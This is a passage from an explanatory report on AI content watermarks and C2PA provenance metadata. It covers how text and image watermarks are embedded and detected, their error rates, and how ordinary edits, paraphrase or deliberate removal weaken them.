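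Anthropic, which uses a version of this method for Claude, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word a 50 per cent chance. One round of the method, called tournament sampling, works like this:

1. Software combines the secret key with the four preceding tokens to give each candidate word a value of 0 or 1. The values look random to anyone without the key.
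2. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. Both may be the same word.
3. The candidate with the higher value wins, and a random choice settles a tie.

If "overcast" has the value 1 and "grey" has 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance of being chosen rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the preceding four tokens are different, the values may be reversed, which favours "grey". Over many sentences neither word becomes more common, but the chosen words have the value 1 more often than they would by chance.

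The standard version has 30 rounds, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*. Each round has its own values, and its winners go on to the next. To check a text, the detector uses the same key to work out the values again and averages them:

```
total = 0
for each token w in the text:
    context = the four tokens before w
    for round = 1 to 30:
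        total = total + value(key, round, context, w)
score = total / (30 × number of tokens)
```

Unmarked text scores about 0.5 on average, and marked text scores higher. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the language model. A more elaborate version replaces the simple average with a score learned from examples.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 and tested it on nearly 20 million live responses. Hamamoto adds that the share of responses given a thumbs-up changed by only 0.01 per cent. This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, although thumbs-up ratings could miss rare errors.

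### Why short, factual and exact text carries less signal

The watermark works only where the model has a real choice. Suppose there are two possible words, and the likelier one has probability *q*. The two draws differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). When they differ, the winner's value averages 0.75, because it is 0 only if both candidates have the value 0. When the draws are the same, the average is 0.5. After one round, the average value of the chosen word is therefore

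```
0.5 + 0.5 × q × (1 − q)
```

The table shows how this affects the length of text needed. The last column gives the number of such choices an average marked text needs to reach a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

| Probability of the likelier word | Average value of the chosen word | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 | About 90 |
| 80% | 0.580 | About 210 |
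| 95% | 0.524 | About 2,400 |
| 100% | 0.500 | No number is enough |

Thirty rounds give a stronger signal than one, but a word with a probability of 100 per cent still adds nothing to it. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". The model also has no choice after "2 + 2 =". If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the corrected words may be too few to carry a detectable watermark.

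Computer code is difficult for the same reason. One wrong symbol can break a program, so the model has fewer choices than in a story, though it can still choose the wording of comments. Researchers measure this freedom as entropy, and Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, name coding as a particularly hard low-entropy task. Images, video and sound are easier to mark, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. Even a small picture contains hundreds of thousands of colour values that software can change slightly. But length can still matter. According to OpenAI's help page, its tool may miss the watermark in very short audio clips.

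### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) explains that the watermark divides the model's vocabulary into groups at each position. The key gives each group a small number of random scores, one of which applies at that position. The software then makes words from high-scoring groups more likely, within a limit called the entropy budget. This limit preserves some of the model's randomness, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

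The detector converts the score of each token's group into a rank *Y* between 0 and 1 and calculates

```
T = sum of −log(1 − Y) over all tokens
```

A token with *Y* = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with *Y* = 0.99 adds 4.6. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so 200 unmarked tokens total about 200, and only 1 per cent of such passages should exceed 234. For 400 tokens, the same 1 per cent threshold is 448. The average needed to reach the threshold therefore falls from 1.17 to 1.12 per token, which makes the watermark easier to detect in longer passages.

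OpenAI's tests showed the same pattern. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

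Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compare textGrain with Gumbel-max, an earlier method in which the key fully determines each word. They study long texts of *n* tokens in which a share *n*^−*a* of the watermark survives editing and the model's uncertainty about each word is about *n*^−*b*. textGrain can be detected when *a* + *b* is below 1/2, and Gumbel-max when 2*a* + *b* is below 1. If *b* is 0.4 and the text has 10,000 tokens, these limits mean that about 40 per cent of the watermark must survive for textGrain and about 6 per cent for Gumbel-max. The theory ignores constant factors, so these percentages show how the methods differ but don't predict results for a real document.

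OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. This finding and the mathematical result can both be true, because the mathematical result concerns long texts in which little of the watermark is left. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that a watermark can preserve as much randomness as textGrain and be easier to detect. They trace textGrain's disadvantage to the small, fixed number of scores per group.

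### When a 1 per cent error rate is higher

A watermark detector's real false positive rate may be higher than the provider advertises. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested text and image watermarks with 1,000 random keys and, for most datasets, 10,000 unmarked items. They found two reasons why a detector with a 1 per cent target could exceed it.

One reason is that many methods guarantee the false-positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, while a provider normally uses a single key. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag unmarked text, and the tenth flags 10 per cent of it. The average is 1 per cent, but a provider using the tenth key would wrongly flag one unmarked text in ten. This can happen when a key favours phrases that people commonly use. With textGrain, the average stayed near 1 per cent, but on the worst dataset 4.5 per cent of keys had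 a rate above 1.5 per cent.

The other reason is that the calibration set may not resemble the text people check. Dao and colleagues calibrated SynthID-Text's learned detector on ordinary web pages. It worked well on other pages from the same collection, but on Python code every key wrongly flagged more than 1.5 per cent of unmarked samples, and the average key flagged more than a third. Code is difficult both because its watermark is weaker and because a badly calibrated detector raises more false alarms on it.

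These results don't give the error rates of the companies' own detectors. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and assume which SynthID detector Google and Anthropic use. Either company could calibrate a separate threshold for code. The test didn't include SynthID-Image, but the calibration method that Gowal and colleagues favour also depends on a suitable set of unmarked examples. They note that a provider can update this set when conditions change.

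For methods whose guarantee is averaged over keys, Dao and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold for *p* from 1 per cent to 0.0025 per cent. If the average false positive rate is 0.0025 per cent, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5 per cent, since otherwise the average would be higher. On 1,000-token passages, the lower threshold left textGrain's true positive rate at 99.9 per cent and reduced that of SynthID-Text's simpler detector from 97.8 to 93.4 per cent. The loss is greater for shorter passages. The remedy doesn't apply to the learned detector, because its guarantee depends on the calibration set.

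### How many detections are correct?

Even when a detector's stated error rates are accurate, the share of its detections that are correct depends on how common watermarked texts are. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If 100 essays carry the watermark, the detector flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about 90 per cent of the flagged essays are watermarked. If only 10 essays carry it, the detector flags 8 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so a flagged essay is more likely to be unmarked.

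The general formula, with *s* for the share of marked texts, *T* for the true positive rate and *F* for the false positive rate, is

```
share of detections that are correct = sT / (sT + (1 − s)F)
```

The table adds two cases with different false positive rates. The last case uses 33 per cent, close to the rate that Dao and colleagues found for Python code with the badly calibrated detector. It keeps the true positive rate at 80 per cent for comparison.

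| Marked texts in 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct detections | False alarms | Detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | About 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8 | About 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 33% | 8 | About 327 | 2% |

A 1 per cent false positive rate therefore does not mean 99 per cent certainty about a particular student. Brookings, a US think tank, considers even that rate unlikely to be good enough for many uses in education.

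The same detector can be much more useful for measuring a large collection. Susser and colleagues compare this with testing wastewater to follow a disease through a town without diagnosing individual people. If the university knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

```
estimated share of marked texts = (share flagged − F) / (T − F)
```

With 89 essays flagged out of 1,000, the estimate is (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10 per cent, which is the true share in the example. The university could use this figure to plan its teaching without accusing anyone. The estimate would cover only texts with that provider's watermark, so it would leave out essays from other AI systems.

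### Where companies used watermarks in 2026

By late 2026, three major providers were watermarking text, but they differed in where they did so and in how they marked other files.

| Company | Images and audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, also used for video | SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 |
| OpenAI | SynthID, on images since May 2026 and supported audio since July | textGrain, announced in October for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU |
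| Anthropic | C2PA manifests on supported image files | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide |

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. For this reason, the company watermarks text automatically only for eligible users in the EU. Developers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for certain models through the API, the service that connects OpenAI's models to other software.

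Anthropic applies its watermark everywhere because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. The watermark covers the same models as the company's Content Credentials, and for nearly all of them it also applies when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says the watermark may be unreliable for several older models if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

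On 6 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. It checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). For video and audio, it shows which segments contain the watermark. The site doesn't check text, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their text detectors.

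### What a detection means

If a detector correctly finds a watermark, an AI system that uses that watermark probably helped to make the content, unless someone forged the mark. Google's website says that such a system likely "edited or generated" a marked file, so the file may be a real photograph that someone edited with AI. The same is true of a file with Claude's "processed" credential.

The strength of a text watermark depends on how many of the words the AI system chose, which can differ greatly from how much of the thinking it did. If someone writes an essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the ideas are the writer's. The watermark disappears if Claude writes an argument and a person then rewrites it entirely in their own words.

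Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases written by people could carry the mark after Claude tidies or translates them. A newspaper that rejected every marked release would therefore exclude some that people wrote. An editor who wants to know who wrote a release would have to ask for drafts or an account of how the writer used Claude.

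## How easily is each kind of mark lost or removed?

Plain metadata and C2PA manifests are usually stored alongside the image data, so a program can remove them without changing how the image looks. A watermark is part of the pixels or words, so it is copied with them, but each edit may weaken it.

A manifest can also fail while it is still in the file. Its signed hash matches only the original bytes, so cropping the picture makes the manifest invalid, as C2PA's designers intended. Susser and colleagues describe AI watermarks and digital signatures as functional opposites, because a signature should break when someone alters a document, while a watermark should remain detectable.

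### Eight ordinary events

The table shows what usually happens to the marks when nobody is trying to remove them. The last row covers a generated text, and the other rows cover the lighthouse picture.

| Event | Plain metadata | C2PA manifest | Robust watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the original file | Stays | Stays valid | Stays |
| Upload to a platform | Often disappears | Often disappears, sometimes after the platform has read it | Usually stays |
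| Conversion to another format | Depends on the program | Disappears or stops matching, unless the program signs a new one | Usually stays |
| Cropping | Often stays, but describes the uncropped picture | Stops matching, unless the editor signs a new one | Usually stays if enough of the picture remains |
| Stronger compression | Depends on the program | Disappears or stops matching, unless the program signs a new one | Usually stays, with a weaker signal |
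| Screenshot | Disappears | Disappears | Often stays |
| AI editing | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool, which may sign a new one | May weaken or disappear, though the tool may add its own |
| Paraphrase of a text | Disappears if the new wording goes into a new file | Stops matching | Weakens or disappears |

OpenAI says that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove or break metadata, and that a watermark is more durable through a screenshot. A device makes a screenshot from the colours on the display, so none of the original picture's metadata reaches the new file. The screenshot may have its own metadata, and a reader could mistake the screenshot's date for the original picture's.

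A picture often goes through several of these events. Suppose people repost the lighthouse picture on three platforms in turn, and each platform has a one-in-two chance of keeping the manifest. Only one copy in eight would still have it at the end. A platform can't pass on a manifest that an earlier one dropped, unless it finds a copy in a separate database. Watermarks wear down more gradually. Each round of compression may weaken the signal, and the detector misses it only when its score falls below the threshold.

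### Why platforms discard metadata

Large platforms rarely show visitors the exact image file a user uploaded. Their software decodes the image into pixels, makes several versions for different screens, and compresses each one into a new file. Unless engineers tell the software to copy the metadata, the new files won't contain it. This is one way metadata can disappear by accident, which Gowal and colleagues note happens often.

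Platforms also have reasons to leave the manifest out, including its size. Suppose a platform shows the lighthouse as a 20-kilobyte thumbnail, and the manifest, with its certificates and a small preview picture, takes up 60 kilobytes. Keeping the manifest would make the file four times as large. Over ten million views, the platform would send an extra 600 gigabytes of data that almost nobody reads. On a slow mobile connection of one megabit per second, each manifest would also add about half a second to the page's loading time.

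Privacy is a stronger reason for platforms to remove metadata. A phone may store the location where someone took a photograph, so a platform that published every file unchanged would reveal some users' home addresses. A platform can recognise a standard location field, but other private details are harder to filter. For example, a ComfyUI workflow may have an API key in an ordinary text box or a client's name in a prompt. Removing all the metadata is safer than judging each entry.

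This protects users only from other visitors. The platform has received the complete file and may keep it, so a user who doesn't trust the platform needs to clean the file before uploading it.

These reasons don't justify dropping all metadata. The IPTC value for AI-generated media is a short standard term that contains no personal details. A platform could copy it into each new file and still remove the location and the prompt, although its engineers would have to build and maintain that exception for every file format. A full manifest is harder to keep because its size and contents vary and the platform's compression breaks its match with the picture.

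### Reading the manifest before dropping it

A platform that wants to label AI pictures can check the manifest on upload, while the hash still matches. It can then store the result in its own database, make the smaller copies without the manifest, and display a label such as "AI-generated" beside the post. Visitors see the fact they are most likely to want without receiving the rest of the manifest's data.

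But the label exists only on that platform. Someone who saves the lighthouse picture and sends it to a friend passes on neither the label nor the manifest. Visitors can't check the signature themselves, so they have to trust that the platform read it correctly. They also can't tell whether the label refers to the whole picture or to one trivial edit.

To pass on a usable record, the platform would have to sign a new manifest for each compressed copy, listing the upload as an ingredient, and protect the private key it signs with. OpenAI argues that "provenance only works if it survives beyond the first platform", and that C2PA's conformance programme gives platforms a trusted way to read the information and pass it along. The programme can make OpenAI's manifests easier for platforms to trust, but it can't force them to spend money on keeping the manifests.

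### Finding out what a platform keeps

An audit has to test the label and the file separately, because a platform can label a post but strip the marks from the file, or the reverse. The auditor uploads a picture with known metadata, a valid manifest and a watermark, and looks for a label on the post. The auditor then downloads the picture as an ordinary visitor would and checks which marks are still in it. Results may differ between the phone app and the website, and they need a date because a platform can change its software at any time.

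In Marshall's scan of Discord, about 6.4 per cent of the image attachments contained ComfyUI metadata, so Discord had delivered at least those files with their metadata intact. That share doesn't measure how often metadata survives on Discord, because many of the other pictures probably came from programs that write no such metadata, or had lost it before anyone posted them there.

A prompt displayed on a website doesn't prove that the downloaded file still contains it. Civitai often shows the settings beside a picture, but a site can read these during the upload and keep them in its database. To protect their privacy, users would need to check both the file and the page, since removing the prompt from the file would leave the copy on the page.

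### Image watermarks after ordinary edits

The best figures for image watermarks come from Google's tests of SynthID-O, the version of SynthID for partner companies. Gowal and colleagues set each detector to flag at most 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. Under worst-case transformations, SynthID-O's detector still found the watermark in 99.72 per cent of marked pictures, compared with 83.37 per cent for the next best method.

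These results are strong evidence that the watermark can survive the kinds of change a file goes through as people share it online. Gowal and colleagues want a watermark to withstand everyday changes, including compression, simple geometric changes and image effects. They chose the range of each transformation by hand, and tried to stop at the point where a picture looked heavily tampered with or its content changed significantly. A picture shrunk to an icon or cropped to a small patch of sky may fall outside that range.

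The choice of tests also affects the comparison between methods. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on which transformations to include, and warn that incomplete tests have led to misleading claims. Google made SynthID-O and chose the tests, so SynthID-O's lead could be smaller on an independent benchmark with different transformations.

By 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. If all of them were edited as harshly as those in the test, a miss rate of 0.28 per cent would leave about 28 million without a detectable mark.

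### When AI redraws the picture

Compression and resizing try to keep the picture the same. An AI editor may instead rebuild it. Suppose someone asks a diffusion model to add a boat to the lighthouse picture. The editor first mixes the picture with random noise and then removes the noise step by step, following the new instruction. The first part works like this:

```
noisy picture = √a × marked picture + √(1 − a) × noise
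```

The value *a* is close to 1 for a light edit and close to 0 for a heavy one. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the watermark changes each by 0.01, and *a* is 0.5. The watermark shrinks to about 0.007, while the noise is typically about 0.71, a hundred times larger.

The noise alone may not defeat the detector, which can combine evidence from hundreds of thousands of pixels. Rebuilding the image is the greater problem. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a diffusion model's training steers the result towards natural-looking pictures, which don't contain the watermark's pattern. The edit can therefore erase the watermark even if the user didn't intend to remove it.

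The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't show how often this happens. Qi and colleagues describe their tables as "hypothetical but realistic" and built them to agree with earlier work, so the numbers aren't measurements of watermark survival. The outcome should also depend on the editing tool. A tool that redraws only the patch of sea around the boat and leaves the other pixels unchanged should preserve more of the watermark than one that rebuilds the whole picture.

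Qi and colleagues suggest two ways to make a watermark harder to erase by accident. A provider could add it while the model generates the picture, or design it to depend on what the picture shows instead of on small changes to the pixels.

If the editing tool adds its own watermark, the new file may still identify an AI system, but the wrong one for some purposes. For example, an investigator trying to find out where the lighthouse came from would instead identify the company whose tool added the boat.

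### Text after a few changed words

Text watermarks survive editing much less well. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for textGrain on passages of 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, with some words replaced by synonyms. The detector's target false positive rate was 1 per cent.

| Words replaced | Passages in which the detector found the watermark |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
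| 25% | 17% |

The 80 per cent rate that OpenAI gives for 200-token passages on psychology comes from a different test, so the difference between 80 and 17 per cent doesn't measure the effect of replacing a quarter of the words. The shorter passages contain less evidence and would probably have a lower rate than the 400-token ones after the same edit.

One changed word can damage the evidence from several others. In SynthID-Text, the key combines each token with the four before it. A token therefore keeps its original value only if all five are unchanged. If an editor replaces a share *r* of the tokens at random places, the share that keeps its evidence is

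```
(1 − r)⁵
```

Replacing 10 per cent of the tokens in a watermarked text leaves evidence of the watermark in about 59 per cent of all tokens, and replacing 25 per cent leaves it in about 24 per cent. textGrain also uses the preceding text, so the effect is probably similar, though it may use a different number of preceding tokens.

The detector's threshold makes the fall steeper. With textGrain's scoring, an unmarked passage of 400 tokens totals about 400, and the threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate is 448. Suppose a marked passage totals 480. If 59 per cent of the extra 80 survives, the total falls to about 447, just below the threshold, and if 24 per cent survives, it falls to about 419. OpenAI's detection rates fell less sharply than this example suggests, which would fit a method that looks back over fewer tokens.

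Changes scattered through a text damage its watermark more than the same number of changes in one place. If someone rewrites only the first quarter of an essay, most of the remaining tokens still carry evidence of the watermark.

### Paraphrase and translation

A full paraphrase changes both the words and their order, and a translation replaces every token. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a 2024 statement by OpenAI, made before it released textGrain, that an earlier text watermark was effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing" but less robust against translation or larger-scale rewording. OpenAI gave no rates in the statement, so we can't tell from it whether textGrain is better or worse than the earlier method.

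Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's watermark may not survive in text that people have "heavily edited, paraphrased, translated, or mixed into other writing", according to documentation quoted by the United Nations University (UNU). Translation by another AI system can also replace one company's watermark with another's. If ChatGPT writes an essay in English and Claude translates it into Portuguese, the translation may carry Anthropic's watermark and no trace of OpenAI's.

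Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that the watermark could serve only as a lead when tracing a text. OpenAI similarly warns, in a statement quoted by Rijo, that good test results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use". Rijo also reports that the company kept the detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives.

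Editing can also distort estimates of how many texts in a collection are watermarked. Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 essays came from an AI system that watermarks its text, and students then replaced a quarter of the words in those 100. With a true positive rate of 17 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector would flag 17 of the 100 and 9 of the other 900. If the university assumed a true positive rate of 80 per cent when correcting for errors, it would estimate that 2 per cent of the essays were marked, when the real share was 10 per cent. To correct the estimate properly, it would need to know how heavily students usually edit.

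### A marked paragraph in a longer document

A watermark can become hard to detect when marked text is pasted into a longer unmarked document, even if nobody changes a word of it. Suppose 400 marked tokens add 80 points to a detector's total score. The total for 400 unmarked tokens typically varies by about 20 points by chance, so 80 stands out clearly. If a writer pastes the marked tokens into a report of 4,000 tokens, they still add 80 points, but the typical variation for unmarked text of that length is about 63 points, and the detector would usually miss the watermark at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

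A detector can avoid this by searching for the marked part. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta whose detector examines many possible stretches of a document and picks out those with unusually high scores. In the paper's tests, it still found marked passages with confidence when other text made the document ten times as long, while detectors that scored the whole document failed. The search also shows an editor which paragraphs to ask about. But a detector that examines more stretches is more likely to find a high score by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold for each.

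TextSeal's detector also gives more weight to words where the language model had several plausible options. This helps with reports that mix free prose and fixed phrases, but it can't restore evidence that a paraphrase has destroyed.

Sander and colleagues found that when developers train a second language model on marked text, its output can also contain a detectable trace of the watermark. A company could use this to find out whether a competitor had trained a model on its model's answers. The same effect makes it harder to tell where a particular essay came from, because the trace could come from either the original model or one that learned from it.

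Detectors catch newer text watermarks more often and with lower error rates. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of OpenAI's target. Mistral also reports that its detector outperforms TextSeal's. A stronger signal allows more editing before the score falls below the detection threshold. A fair comparison with textGrain would still require testing both on the same passages with the same words changed.

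### Determined removal

Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can choose whichever change does the most damage to its marks. Anyone can delete plain metadata or a manifest with almost no effort, even if the record is signed. Susser and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem with C2PA's approach. They point out that a platform could deter deletion only by treating files without a record as suspicious, which would require people to attach records to genuine photographs too.

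Removing a watermark is harder than removing metadata because the attacker has to change the content while keeping the picture or text usable. For text, the results on replacing words with synonyms suggest that this is fairly easy. A student who rewrites an AI essay to make it sound more personal may remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

For images, the 99.72 per cent result doesn't measure resistance to a skilled attacker. Gowal and colleagues treat robustness to everyday changes and security against malicious use as separate requirements. They think perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. They are also concerned about access to the detector, because an attacker who can use it learns whether an attempt has worked. A provider can limit the number of checks, but a public tool such as OpenAI's verification website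 still gives attackers some of this information.

Some cases fall between ordinary loss and deliberate removal. Qi and colleagues describe one in which a person suspects that an AI editor will weaken the watermark and asks it for a plausible change, such as better lighting. The result could look the same as an innocent edit, so an investigator can't infer from a missing watermark that someone meant to remove it.

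Deliberate removal also makes an average survival rate misleading. Suppose 5 per cent of the AI pictures on a platform are meant to deceive, and 20 per cent of those still have a detectable watermark, compared with 90 per cent of the others. Overall, 86.5 per cent of the AI pictures would keep their watermark, but the detector would miss four out of five of the deceptive ones. Those missed pictures would make up about 30 per cent of the AI pictures without a detectable watermark.

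## What is gained and risked by combining metadata with watermarks?

A C2PA manifest can hold a detailed, signed history but is easy to lose. A watermark usually lasts longer but has room for little more than a reference number. OpenAI puts both in its images and says they "reinforce each other". The combination is most useful when the watermark's number can be used to find a stored copy of the lost manifest. But the manifest and watermark can contradict each other, and someone may have forged one of them.

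### Recovering a lost manifest

Suppose the image service wants to be able to recover the lighthouse picture's manifest. It gives the picture a unique identifier and embeds this as the watermark's payload. It then signs a manifest that contains a fingerprint of the picture and puts a copy of the manifest in a manifest store. The service has to embed the watermark before signing, because if the pixels changed afterwards, the picture would no longer match the manifest's hash.

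Later, someone finds a copy of the picture with no manifest. In the design that Awan and Collomosse use, recovery has four steps:

1. A decoder reads the identifier from the pixels.
2. A shared register gives the address of the manifest with that identifier.
3. The software downloads the manifest and checks its signature.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the copy and compares it with the one in the manifest.

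The fourth step guards against a copied watermark. If someone transferred the watermark from the lighthouse image to a photograph of a flooded street, the identifier would lead to a genuine manifest for the wrong picture.

Here the fingerprint is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture, and similar pictures get similar lists. If *q* is the copy's list and *r* the stored one, the software accepts the manifest when

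```
distance(q, r) ≤ R
```

A larger limit *R* accepts more heavily edited copies but also more wrong pictures. Awan and Collomosse tested four networks on 1,000 photographs. They made 5,000 copies with mild edits, such as compression or a 5 per cent crop, and 2,000 pictures with another picture's identifier. They set each network's limit 20 per cent above the largest distance produced by a mild edit, so all the edited copies passed by design. The table shows how many of the wrong pictures each network rejected.

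| Network | What its developers trained it for | Wrong pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Classifying objects | 20.9% |
| SimProv | Matching versions of a photograph | 73.6% |
| DINO | Learning general visual features | 99.7% |
| SSCD | Detecting copies | 100% |

With the weakest network, a copied watermark would succeed about four times in five. Even the perfect score comes from a fairly easy test, because the researchers paired pictures at random, whereas a forger could choose two that look alike. A forger could also make a small change, such as removing one person from a crowd. Young and colleagues warn that such a change can alter a picture's meaning but not its fingerprint.

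### When is a recovered manifest reliable?

Young and colleagues therefore require more than a similar fingerprint. They accept only two results as high-confidence validation:

- The file contains a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and the manifest's hash matches the file.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and that manifest's hash matches the file exactly.

Either result shows that the file and the signed statements about it are unchanged, though the statements may still be false. Young and colleagues say Microsoft could also vouch for the statements if it had generated and signed the file on its own secure servers.

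A fingerprint alone doesn't qualify, because it can produce false matches. Young and colleagues give the same low rating when a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that full confidence comes from the signature and the exact hash, which prove the match however the software found the manifest.

The need for an exact hash limits what recovery can achieve. Suppose there are 100 copies of the lighthouse picture online. Ten still have a valid manifest, five have lost it but are otherwise identical to the original, and platforms have recompressed the other 85. If software can read the identifier in all five and in 80 of the 85, recovery raises the number of copies with a manifest from 10 to 95, but the number with high-confidence validation only from 10 to 15. For the other 80, the recovered manifest probably describes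 the picture the copy came from, but the software can't rule out an important edit.

Young and colleagues listed 60 possible combinations of results from the three methods, of which 20 give high confidence. They expect most files to have no usable record until C2PA is more common, so this doesn't mean that a third of real files would give high confidence.

They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, while forensic investigators also see the weaker ones. This would prevent many misleading labels, but a member of the public who checked one of the 80 recompressed copies would learn nothing. Google's and OpenAI's public tools instead report a watermark even when there is no manifest. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends reading the manifest and watermark results independently, and describes no step that uses the watermark to recover a manifest. Users of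 these tools therefore get an answer more often, but with less information about what it means.

### When the marks disagree

In OpenAI's sample result, the check finds a trusted manifest but no watermark. The manifest's hash still matches the file, so later editing can't have removed the watermark. Either the service never added a detectable one or the detector missed it, and neither is a reason to doubt the manifest.

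A conflict over whether AI made the picture is more serious. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, sorted the possible results as follows:

| Manifest | AI watermark | What the marks show together |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Neither gives any evidence |
| Missing or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI, but no signed history |
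| Valid | Not found | The signed history is the only evidence |
| Valid, and records AI | Found | The marks agree |
| Valid, but doesn't record AI | Found | The marks contradict each other |

To study the last case, the researchers generated 500 pictures with AI and added one of Meta's watermarks. They signed one set of copies with a manifest that recorded AI generation, and another with a manifest that recorded only an edit. Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The researchers then submitted both copies of one picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site, which didn't check the watermark. The site described the first copy as AI-generated and the second as edited by a person.

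Metadata and watermarks can contradict each other because one program checks a signature over the metadata, another looks for a signal in the pixels, and neither uses the other's result. Different communities developed the two systems, and no specification requires anyone to compare their results. C2PA also allows a signer to leave out the fact that AI made a picture, so a contradiction can arise without a forged signature or a stolen key.

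The site did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate, because the researchers had issued it themselves. A reader who accepted only "trusted" manifests would therefore have rejected both. Nemecek and colleagues argue that an ordinary editing program with a trusted certificate could produce the same contradiction without triggering a warning, by recording its own edit without checking for an older watermark. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it with such a certificate.

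The researchers' remedy is a joint check that reads both the watermark and the manifest, and flags a picture if it has an AI watermark but a valid manifest with no mention of AI. The check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. Some of these had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing. In every watermarked image, the decoder read at least 90 per cent of the watermark's 256 bits correctly, above the 75 per cent required for a detection.

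This is good evidence that software can find contradictions when the watermark is strong. It doesn't show that a picture with contradictory marks is a fake, because AI generated all the test pictures. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust, the tool may watermark the whole photograph. If the next program then records only its own edit, the photograph will fail the joint check even though it shows a real event. It would also fail if someone copied an AI watermark onto it. Nemecek and colleagues call such a picture an "authenticated fake", but a newspaper should treat the contradiction as a reason to ask for the original file.

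The procedure that Young and colleagues recommend would miss every contradiction of this kind, because it accepts a file with a valid manifest and a matching hash without looking for a watermark. Checking both marks is safer for an important picture. Young and colleagues also suggest a related safeguard, in which a platform would compare the manifest in a file with earlier records in manifest stores. They leave open whether those stores should be central or separate.

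Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for existing watermarks before they sign. This could prevent many accidental contradictions. But an editing program would then need access to the detectors of every major AI company, and companies have been cautious about giving it.

### Making real pictures look fake, and fake ones look real

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for an attempt to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Combining metadata with watermarks helps against some of these attacks more than others.

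Combining metadata with watermarks helps most when someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph to discredit it. A tool that reads only the watermark would report AI involvement, but one that also recovers the metadata manifest could show what changed, if the manifest records the edit and its hash still matches.

In another case, the attacker changes an unsigned date to make an old disaster look current or a current event look old. A tool that displays only signed records would ignore the false date. But it would also ignore accurate unsigned dates, so it wouldn't help a witness whose phone can't sign photographs.

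The combination is much weaker when an attacker gives a real photograph to an AI system and asks for a similar picture. Both marks on the new picture are accurate, and a detector correctly identifies it as synthetic, but the attacker uses this result to claim that the original is fake too. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only reliable protection against this claim. A public store of photographers' manifests could add evidence by showing when they signed their work.

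Combining metadata with watermarks also does little against someone who removes both and then signs an AI picture as a camera photograph, because no watermark is left to contradict the new manifest. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

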